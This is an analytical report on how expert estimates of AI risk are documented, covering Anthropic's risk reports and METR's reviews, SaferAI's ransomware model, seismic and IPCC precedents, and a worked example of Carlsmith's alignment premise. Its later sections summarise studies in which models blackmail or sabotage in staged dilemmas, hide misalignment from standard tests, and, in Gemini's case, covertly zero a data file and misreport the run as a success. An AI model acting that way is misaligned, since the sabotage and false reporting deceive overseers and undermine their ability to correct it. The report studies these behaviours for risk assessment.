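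METR still agreed with the rating, because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

Most readers could not have found the miscounted answer, because outsiders can trace the rating only to "a survey of 16 staff". In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the section contained no specific redactions for it to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the internal tasks and the survey.

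### From "very low" to "low"

In its later report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings show that the estimated risk rose twice, but not by how much.

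The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, which makes it easier to follow. One claim, supported by four others, is that severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely".

| Basis | Rating of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave | Somewhat unlikely |
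| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Four weaker arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts at even odds of hidden misalignment and each argument divides the odds by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But the arguments partly depend on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight without leaving evidence. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could make all four arguments look reassuring, the probability of hidden misalignment is about 10%. Anthropic's layout shows this dependence, but without numbers readers cannot calculate how much it matters.

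In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

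### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

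Both versions would be defensible if Anthropic thought there was, say, a 40% chance that it had passed two. But a reader of the public version would reasonably assume the chance was close to zero. The public version left out the uncertainty in the private one, much as IPCC summaries leave out low-confidence findings from the underlying chapters.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low. But it disagrees about the threshold and finds it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

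### What Anthropic redacted

METR published that review on 5 November together with a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

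In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It would instead give evaluators access close to an employee's and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's benchmark scores. The table compares the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

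| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that the public can't see. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

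Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of declassified intelligence reports usually get less than that. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In METR's earlier study of four AI companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

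The redactions matter most for forecasts of AI progress. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress accelerating further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. A critic who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress soon therefore can't check whether METR considered it properly.

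Readers also have to guess how strong the hidden evidence is. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that a stronger argument exists than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. The lower end of METR's overall range, 1.3, is above the lowest public estimate of 1.1, so perhaps the private evidence counted against the lowest estimates, though nobody outside can check that either.

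Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### A ransomware attack in ten steps

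Anthropic lists test results and a rating but gives little explanation of how the results support the rating. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have tried to make that connection for cyberattacks. Their paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of attack, including ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

The ransomware model has ten risk factors. The researchers link each factor to one of two benchmarks and use five tasks from that benchmark to mark levels of AI capability. For each level, experts give a best guess of the factor's value, a range and a written reason. They revise their answers in a second round under the IDEA protocol. Here is an invented version with two factors.

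| Hardest task the AI can do | Attacker gets in | Attacker then locks the files | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Task 3 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Task 5 | 30% | 60% | 18% |

When a developer releases a model that can do task 5, anyone can read off the new estimate without asking the experts again. A security specialist who thinks that better AI won't help attackers get in can keep the first factor at 10% and get an estimate of 6%. This kind of risk model can also show where attackers get stuck. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes the approach, gives the example of moving through a large codebase, where an attacker without AI might have very little chance of success.

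With ten factors at five levels, the procedure requires 50 estimates from each expert, and every estimate needs its own range and reason. At ten minutes per estimate, the first round takes over eight hours, and a second round follows. The experts do the work in their own time over weeks or months.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses language models as simulated experts, in part separately from the human panel. The models can write 50 reasons in minutes, but their agreement is weak evidence. Copies of one model learned from the same data, and different models share much of it, so they may all make the same mistake. The IPCC's workshop paper also warned that language models tend to be overconfident.

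Small errors in the steps can compound into a large one. Suppose all ten factors are multiplied and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If every estimate is too high by that much, perhaps because the experts all overrate what a benchmark task shows about real attacks, the result is about 58 times too high. Publishing each expert's range and reasons alongside the combined figure would help readers judge which case is closer to the truth.

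### How the documents compare

The table applies the tests from the start of the report to the examples above.

| | Traceable | Checkable | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on jobs by Bengio and colleagues | To published research | Partly, since nobody can recompute "some" and "others" | Barely, without a stated size or period |
| Anthropic's ratings | To named tests and surveys, many of them private | Partly by the public, much better by METR | Roughly, between Anthropic's own reports |
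| SaferAI's ransomware model | To each step, and to the reasons if published | Yes, where data on real attacks exist | Yes, with attacks modelled the same way |

The ransomware model does best because it addresses the narrowest question. Companies suffer ransomware attacks every week, so researchers can compare at least some of the model's ten factors with what attackers achieve. Few records exist of an AI sabotaging its developer, and none exist of an AI permanently disempowering humanity.

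The ratings are also hard to compare across institutions. If another developer called its risk of sabotage "low", nobody could tell whether its models were more dangerous than those whose risk Anthropic rated "very low", or whether it used the words differently. The two companies could settle that without revealing confidential evidence by publishing the probability range they attach to each term, as the IPCC and US intelligence agencies do.

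## What documentation costs

Each expert working on SaferAI's ransomware model has to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. This is a small project by the standards of earthquake engineering.

### Years of expert time

Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, reviewed several large hazard studies that followed the SSHAC guidelines. The table counts only the experts who made the judgments, not the reviewers, facilitators or researchers who presented data to them. (Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the planned US store for radioactive waste.)

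| Study | SSHAC level | Experts judging | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes, Yucca Mountain, 1996 | 4 | 10 | three years |
| Earthquakes, Yucca Mountain, 1998 | 4 | 25 | four years |
| Four Swiss nuclear plants, 2004 | 4 | 21 | four years |
| Ground motion, eastern North America, 2004 | 3 | 3 | four years |
| Volcanoes, Yucca Mountain, 2008 update | 4 | 8 | four years, one of them for drilling |

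The sponsor of the ground-motion study chose Level 3 to avoid the high cost of Level 4, but the study still took four years. Durations are easier to find than prices. According to NRC guidance, the biggest jump in time, effort and cost is between Levels 2 and 3, and the manager of a Level 3 or 4 study is expected to spend at least half their working time on it.

Experts assessed the seismic hazard at the Swiss nuclear plants twice. Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, counts 13 workshops and 17 elicitation meetings in the original study. The refinement involved 25 key experts from nine countries and lasted from 2008 to 2013, according to swissnuclear (2024), the industry body that ran it. The operators hoped that a Level 4 study would satisfy the regulator, ENSI. But swissnuclear (2024) reports in its reply to ENSI's review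 team that the team rejected the results for safety-relevant uses, citing six problems with the part on earthquake sources.

One of the six concerned the experts' estimates of the largest possible earthquake. Renault reports that the project had decided not to improve these estimates because tests suggested that doing so would barely change the average hazard. ENSI credited the refinement project with advancing the state of the art, and its reviewers could use the record to identify exactly which parts they rejected. Still, a thorough record can't guarantee acceptance, as the NRC also warns.

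Some of the burden is avoidable. Hanks and colleagues describe Level 4 studies as short bursts of work separated by long gaps in which people forget a lot, and recommend holding workshops closer together and having databases ready before the start. They also think experts should document only their final assessments. Earlier US guidance had asked for the reasons behind every revision, but the Department of Energy declined to follow it in the 2008 volcano study, partly because experts might be reluctant to change their minds once an early view was in writing. That seems plausible, though it is based on experience rather than an experiment. Documenting only final assessments also prevents readers from seeing who changed their mind, which the two rounds of the IDEA protocol would show.

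A record can also become too big to use. The logic trees in past studies had around 10²⁰ combinations of branches, and outsiders struggled to repeat the calculations. For the Yucca Mountain and Swiss earthquake studies, analysts built simplified models that ran about 100 times faster. They did so after the projects had ended, so it is unclear whether the original experts would endorse them.

### Volunteers and forecasters

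*Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), the briefing for the IPCC's February workshops, describes the workload of the IPCC's volunteer authors but does not give it in hours. For one working group's report, 200 to 250 participants attend four meetings of five days each. That adds up to 4,000 to 5,000 working days, or roughly 20 years of one person's work, not counting the writing done outside the meetings.

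Working Group III also received about 54,000 review comments on its latest report, and authors had to reply to every one. Assuming ten minutes per reply, that is 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The IPCC would need most of the meetings even if it kept no record of its reasoning, but the written replies exist largely for the record. Such replies let investigators reconstruct the glacier error.

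Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament wrote about 30,000 words each. All of them had to write, so the tournament's results can't show how much the writing contributed to dropout. In the later study of AI cruxes, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, assuming the average time in each camp equaled the median.

Organizers can reduce the burden by making comments optional, as in the African wildlife survey, but then some estimates have no reasons attached. When comments are compulsory, experts may give empty answers, as in EFSA's Delphi example.

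### When giving reasons makes people worse

Writing down reasons can also change the judgment itself. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Before rating them, some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the students who just rated the jams. In another experiment, 243 students chose among university courses, and those who had analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

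Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to match. A student might write that a jam is lumpy, because lumps are easy to describe, and then rate it lower even though the lumps hardly affected how much they enjoyed it.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) found that self-described basketball experts picked fewer winners when they analysed their reasons first. But in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at guessing how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating uncertain facts.

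In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choice. People who had to write down a reason against their answer judged their chances of being right more realistically. Writing down a reason in favour made no clear difference, perhaps because people had already thought of one.

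None of these tasks is much like forecasting an unprecedented disaster. A basketball fan has watched hundreds of games and may have good instincts that analysis can disturb, but no forecaster has comparable experience with superintelligence. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is probably closer to McMackin and Slovic's task of estimating uncertain facts, so the jam experiment is a weak argument against written reasons here. The experiment by Koriat and colleagues suggests that asking every forecaster for the best reason their number might be wrong would be an easy improvement.

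### Answering for the reasoning or the result

People also think differently when they expect to justify themselves to someone. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under rather narrow conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. They tend to drift towards the audience's views if they know them, and to defend what they have already said if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves.

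Published estimates of AI risk often don't meet these conditions. A researcher at a safety organization can guess what colleagues think about p(doom), and an executive can guess what investors think. Someone who gives a number on a podcast and writes up the reasons a month later is also poorly placed to reconsider it.

Lerner and Tetlock also thought it better to hold people accountable for their reasoning (*process accountability*) than for whether they turn out to be right (*outcome accountability*). Most of the research behind this view consisted of short laboratory studies. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues describe a much longer test, a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to four groups.

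| Group | What participants answered for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Least accurate |
| Process | How well they reasoned | More accurate than the control group, and their explanations helped others most |
| Outcome | Accuracy | More accurate than the process group, by a margin that grew over time |
| Hybrid | Both | More accurate than the process group, with more helpful explanations than the outcome group |

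For ordinary questions, this supports both scoring forecasters and asking for their reasons. For human extinction, nobody can be held accountable for the outcome, so the relevant comparison is between the process group and the control group. That comparison favours written records, but the process group's guidelines came from research on forecasting questions that resolve, where people can learn what works. Researchers get no such feedback on extinction forecasts, so they can't be sure that the same habits help.

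The benefit to other people may matter more. A reader who wants to form their own view of AI risk is in much the same position as the people who read the process group's explanations, so written reasons could improve the reader's accuracy even if they did nothing for the author's.

### Numbers that are easy to defend

*Defensive judgment* means choosing what is easiest to justify instead of what one believes. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that people who expected to justify a purchase were more likely to choose a compromise, such as the medium-priced of three cameras. Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) found that adding irrelevant personal details to useful information about someone made people's predictions less extreme, and that the details had a larger effect on people who had to justify their answers.

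Suppose an AI researcher privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, mostly because of a general impression from years of working with these systems. The researcher must fill in a form that requires evidence. Two surveys with medians near 10% can be cited and a general impression can't, so the researcher enters 10%. The recorded estimate is traceable, but it isn't what the researcher believes. If many experts do this, the published estimates will also be closer together than the experts' real ones.

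Organizers can reduce the temptation by first collecting each expert's estimate privately and publishing it under an alias. They should still tell experts beforehand that they will have to explain their estimates, given what Lerner and Tetlock found about timing. Accepting "mostly a general impression" as an honest answer on the form would also help.

Documentation can also lead to *ritual compliance*, where people fill in the form but it doesn't affect how they reason. Surgical safety checklists may be an example. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8% when eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed hospitals to adopt such checklists. The hospitals reported using them in nearly every operation, but deaths fell only from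 0.71 to 0.65%, a change that could easily be chance. Some teams may just have ticked the boxes, but Ontario's death rate was also low to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

Reviewers who see only the completed form can't reliably detect box-ticking. Raters who tried out the US intelligence grading scale complained that it rewarded this. A better check is to pick a few records at random and question their authors. If an author can't say what would have made the estimate twice as high, the written reasons probably had little influence on it.

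### Evidence that authors can't publish

Some evidence would do harm if it became public. An author can often describe it without revealing the harmful part.

| What full disclosure would reveal | Who could suffer | What the author can often still publish |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who reported a safety problem | The employee | How the person knew, and whether others confirmed it |
| A new training method | The company | How much it changed the estimate |
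| How testers got a model to plan an attack | The public | How often they succeeded, and with what skills and resources |

An author can also publish the estimate with and without the secret evidence, such as "7%, or 4% without the withheld tests", so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. This can still leak information, since competitors may guess what kind of result would raise the figure by three percentage points.

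*Graded access* gives different readers different versions. The public might get a summary, vetted researchers the data, and a regulator everything. US intelligence agencies have long worked this way, but such a system is hard to set up quickly. In December 2011, a US biosecurity board recommended removing key details from two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Officials looked for a way to share those details with people who needed them, but didn't find a workable one in time. After participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the board changed its position on revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012 with their methods. AI developers would therefore do well to agree on who gets access before they have a dangerous result.

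Trusted reviewers, such as METR at Anthropic, read the secret evidence and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission to do another review has a reason to soften criticism. A company can also withhold embarrassing evidence by claiming it is dangerous to release. It helps if the reviewer can say publicly whether a redaction was justified, and if more than one reviewer sees the evidence.

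A developer can also commit itself to a private record without revealing it. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. If the developer later releases the file, anyone can rerun the function and check that the string matches. Changing even one word would produce a different string, so the developer can't quietly improve its old reasoning. This check doesn't test whether the reasoning was good.

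### Matching effort to stakes

To limit costs when new data on earthquake hazard appear, NRC guidance recommends starting with a Level 1 study, which a small team can do from available information. The team compares the result with the existing hazard estimate and moves to a more expensive level only if the difference matters. If the new data affect only one component, such as the list of past earthquakes, experts can revise that component alone. They can also adapt one regional study to particular sites, so several plants share the cost of the most demanding work.

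A similar calculation works for other estimates. Suppose a full record costs $6,000 of an expert's time, and a funder is about to spend $10 million based on the estimate. If there is a 2% chance that the record exposes a mistake that would have wasted a tenth of the money, it saves $20,000 on average, which is more than it costs. A full record would be a waste for a remark in an interview, but the speaker could still name the event, the period and the main reason in about a minute.

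Within a single estimate, most of the work should go into the inputs that affect the answer most, as EFSA recommends. This went wrong in the Swiss case because the project and its regulator disagreed about which inputs deserved the effort. Hanks and colleagues advise sponsors to choose the level of a study with the regulator, and it seems sensible to agree on the important inputs in the same meeting. Besides the time it takes, the design of an elicitation affects the quality of the data, how engaged the experts are, and whether others accept the results, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane point out in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*.

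### AI tools for tracking sources

Much of documentation is clerical work, such as finding papers, linking claims to passages and sorting comments. Skea and colleagues hope AI can take over some of it. They expect "provenance tracking" to make the links between the IPCC's findings and the underlying studies more transparent and robust. A system that searches a fixed collection of papers could, for example, list contradictory claims and attach citations to each.

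They also list ways the links could fail. An error early in a chain of steps can carry through to the end. Companies update or withdraw their models, so a search run in 2026 may give different results in 2029. Someone could write papers designed to fool the screening software. Although software can log what went into a model and what came out, nobody can fully explain why the model classified one paper as relevant and another as irrelevant.

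Skea and colleagues cite a 2024 report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that found a lack of rigorous evaluations of such tools. Researchers have done more to study whether the sources that AI systems cite support what the systems write. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check four AI search engines. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the statements in medical answers by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it gave. Developers have since replaced all of these systems, so current error rates are probably lower, but a team should measure them on its own material.

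A team can check a tool's links between claims and sources by sampling them. If ten of 200 links are wrong, a person who checks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one bad link, with far less work than checking them all. Someone who finds two or three should check the rest. The team should also save the exact passage behind each link, along with the date and the model version, so that later readers can check the link without running the search again.

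## One AI estimate documented under each convention

An expert documenting a judgment about AI could borrow from any of the conventions described so far. The table compares their requirements. In the table, "elicitation" means a SHELF workshop with a dossier, and "tournament" means the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

| | IPCC | US intelligence | NUSAP | Elicitation | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
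| Event and period | Specific enough to mean something | Nature and timing of the outcome | Unit, with date or place | Exact definition | Exact question |
| Sources | Citations in the chapter | Endnote for each statement that depends on one | Not required | Dossier | Optional |
| Source quality | Evidence rating | Source descriptors | Pedigree scores | Experts discuss it | Optional |
| Agreement | Agreement rating | Significant differences between agencies | Range of scores | Each expert's figures | Range of forecasts |
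| Assumptions | Yes | Yes, and what follows if they are wrong | Scores in a separate matrix | In the organizers' file | Optional |
| Alternatives | Other outcomes, where appropriate | Other plausible explanations | One criterion for assumptions | Reasons for high and low values | In team summaries |
| Individual reasons | No | No | Scores only | Main reasons, without names | Yes |
| What would change the estimate | No | Signs to watch for | No | No | Only in the later study of cruxes |

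No column covers everything. Intelligence analysts have to say what would change their minds, but they don't have to say which analyst believed what. Tournament organizers recorded each forecaster's beliefs but, for the most part, not what would change them.

### What the 40% refers to

Carlsmith gave 40% to his third premise, which is about the advanced planning systems he calls APS systems. The premise is that by 2070 it will be "much harder" to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever input they meet in use, than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. For this estimate, he assumes that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them.

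An aligned system in this sense only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, so a model with a flaw that nobody triggers would still count as aligned. Carlsmith doesn't define "much harder", so we assume here that it means developers need at least a year longer.

He also gives 35% for the same premise without assuming strong incentives. Since he puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, readers can calculate his probability for the premise when incentives are weak, which he never states. If that probability is *x*, then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × *x* = 35%, so *x* is 15%. That fits his explanation that misaligned systems are less likely to look attractive when few people want APS systems.

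Suppose an analyst in December 2026 reads four recent studies and also estimates 40%. Carlsmith chose his number in 2021, so he couldn't have based it on these studies. The ratings, scores and conditional probabilities in the records below are invented for illustration.

### Four studies that bear on the premise

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in staged dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A set a tenth that size, in which the model advises a *user* with a dilemma, worked equally well though it looked quite unlike the test. If training on so few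 examples keeps carrying over to new situations, aligned systems may not be much harder to build than unaligned ones.

A low score on a standard test can also mislead. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure code, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, some of this hidden misalignment remained after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. A developer who ran only the standard test would think the model was ready to release, as the second half of Carlsmith's premise describes. People often ask for Python strings, so the flaw would show up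 in use.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in frontier models from six developers. In one simulation, run on 12 models, the model works at an AI company on an experiment that, according to its files, it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, reported the run as a success and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none.

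Someone worried about alignment will point to Gemini, and someone less worried will point to the other ten models. But Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly against Gemini, whose output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Zero cases in 20 runs is also weak reassurance about any one model, since a model that sabotages 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs.

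The fourth study tests whether good training survives later training that rewards bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small open model to follow a written constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two models' rates were about the same. The constitution-trained model gave 92% of its harmful answers after arguing that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks but cheated less than the original model on unrelated writing tasks.

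Other results are also mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced misbehaviour by training models on documents about how they are meant to behave. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override the effect.

### The IPCC version

An IPCC team might write this:

> Current training reduces misbehaviour in language models but does not remove it (medium evidence, high agreement). It is unclear whether aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (limited evidence, low agreement). The evidence is indirect, because none of the four studies tested systems known to meet the definition of APS, and most of the behaviour they measured was not power-seeking. Dubiński and colleagues found flaws that standard tests miss,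 so alignment may be harder than it looks, but it may also be easier, since inexpensive training carried over to new situations in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. Reviewers of the premise gave it probabilities as different as 0.1% and 80%.

The 40% has disappeared, because the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues don't allow a probability when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

Splitting the account into two findings made it clear that the studies agree well about current models, which a single rating for the whole paragraph would have hidden. If the team did publish a probability, it should also consider stating the probability of the opposite outcome, because readers may interpret "a 40% chance that alignment is much harder" differently from "a 60% chance that it isn't".

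### The pedigree version

For a pedigree score, the analyst first has to say which inputs the 40% depends on. There are three here:

- training leaves some misbehaviour behind
- standard tests can miss it
- both problems will carry over to APS systems

The analyst gives the third an even chance. The analyst puts the premise at 70% if the problems carry over and 10% if they don't, which averages to 40%.

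Van Der Sluijs and colleagues adapted their criteria to an energy model, and the analyst can do the same for AI. The second column describes what would earn the top score of 4.

| Criterion | Top score | Misbehaviour remains | Tests miss it | Problems carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Power-seeking by APS systems | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Empirical basis | Large samples from real use | 2 | 2 | 1 |
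| Method | Standard tests that several teams have repeated | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Validation | Test results that match behaviour in real use | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strength | | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The method score is 3 because Dubiński and colleagues repeated their main experiment on several models and with different training runs. Validation scores 1 in the first two columns because there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues mention one real case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

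The third input is by far the weakest and also affects the estimate most, so it would be deep in the danger zone of the diagnostic diagram. Lowering its probability from 50% to 20% would reduce the estimate to 22%, and raising it to 80% would increase the estimate to 58%. In NUSAP notation, the estimate's numeral is 40, its unit is "per cent chance by 2070, given the first two premises", and its spread is 22 to 58. The assessment could be "direction of error unknown".

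### The intelligence version

ODNI's rules require a likelihood term, and 40% falls in the range for "unlikely". The analyst could write:

> If developers can build APS systems by 2070 and have strong reasons to, building aligned ones is unlikely to take at least a year longer than building misaligned ones that look fit to deploy. A small training set cut one model's misbehaviour in staged dilemmas from 22% to about 3% (endnote 1). Other models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a request resembled their bad training data (endnote 2). One frontier model repeatedly sabotaged research in a simulation (endnote 3), though it may have been reacting to signs of a test. A small model lost much of its good behaviour when later training rewarded breaking the rules (endnote 4). We assume that developers will train APS systems roughly as they train language models now. If they find a way to inspect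 a system's goals directly, the extra year becomes very unlikely. We have low confidence in our judgment because every source describes current models. We would raise our estimate if training that worked on one generation of models failed on the next, and lower it if outside auditors found no hidden flaws in several generations. Carlsmith gave the same probability in 2021, before these studies.

Readers would also learn from endnote 1 that Anthropic's researchers were testing their own company's model, and from endnote 3 that the researchers designed the simulation to provoke failures.

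### What the analyst had to decide each time

In all three versions, the weak point is the step from current models to APS systems. One analyst wrote all three from the same four studies, so this agreement is weak evidence, and the differences between the versions are more useful.

| Version | What a reader sees of the 40% | What the analyst had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nothing | Whether the evidence justifies a number |
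| Pedigree | 40%, with a spread and a weak input | How well current models stand in for APS systems |
| Intelligence | "Unlikely" | Which future events would change the estimate |

The word "unlikely" could mislead someone used to IPCC reports. On the IPCC's scale, 40% is "about as likely as not", which sounds much more worrying.

Each version also leaves something out. The intelligence paragraph omits the fact that reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 80%. ODNI tells analysts to bring significant disagreements to the reader's attention, but this paragraph would probably meet that standard unless another agency had published a different view. The pedigree scores don't show which studies support the premise and which count against it. The IPCC account doesn't show whether its authors privately put the risk at 5% or 90%.

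An analyst could avoid most of these problems by publishing the number, the three inputs and the signs to watch for on a single page. Among the conventions, only the IPCC's rule against giving a probability on weak evidence prevents this. That rule makes sense for a panel that speaks for a whole field, but an individual who already has a number in mind might as well publish it.

### Beside a bare 25%

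Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" can't be compared with the analyst's 40%, because the two estimates concern different events. It also doesn't show what he thinks about alignment, since he might consider alignment easy and expect people to misuse AI, or the reverse.

The analyst's record lets readers compare estimates. Eli Lifland gave the same premise 75% and Ben Garfinkel gave it 15%, so a reader can ask both whether they expect current problems to carry over to APS systems. Readers can also see how much the answer affects the final risk. Raising the premise's probability from 22% to 58%, with Carlsmith's other five probabilities unchanged, raises the total from 2.8% to 7.4%. If the analyst publishes a new record in 2028, readers can check which entries changed.

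### When the evidence fits many probabilities

A critic could accept every entry in the record and still reject the 40% estimate. The critic would argue that, for unprecedented events, reasonable people can start from different priors and so reach many different probabilities from the same evidence.

A lack of precedent alone doesn't cause this problem. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit by an asteroid could still agree on the chance of a hit next year, because they share a theory of gravity and would interpret each new measurement of the asteroid's path the same way. AI researchers disagree about the mechanism. One may think that models mostly behave well because training works, while another thinks they do so because they can't yet gain much by misbehaving. Both theories predict that most current models will pass a sabotage test. If they predict it equally strongly, the result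 has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves estimates of 10% and 80% unchanged.

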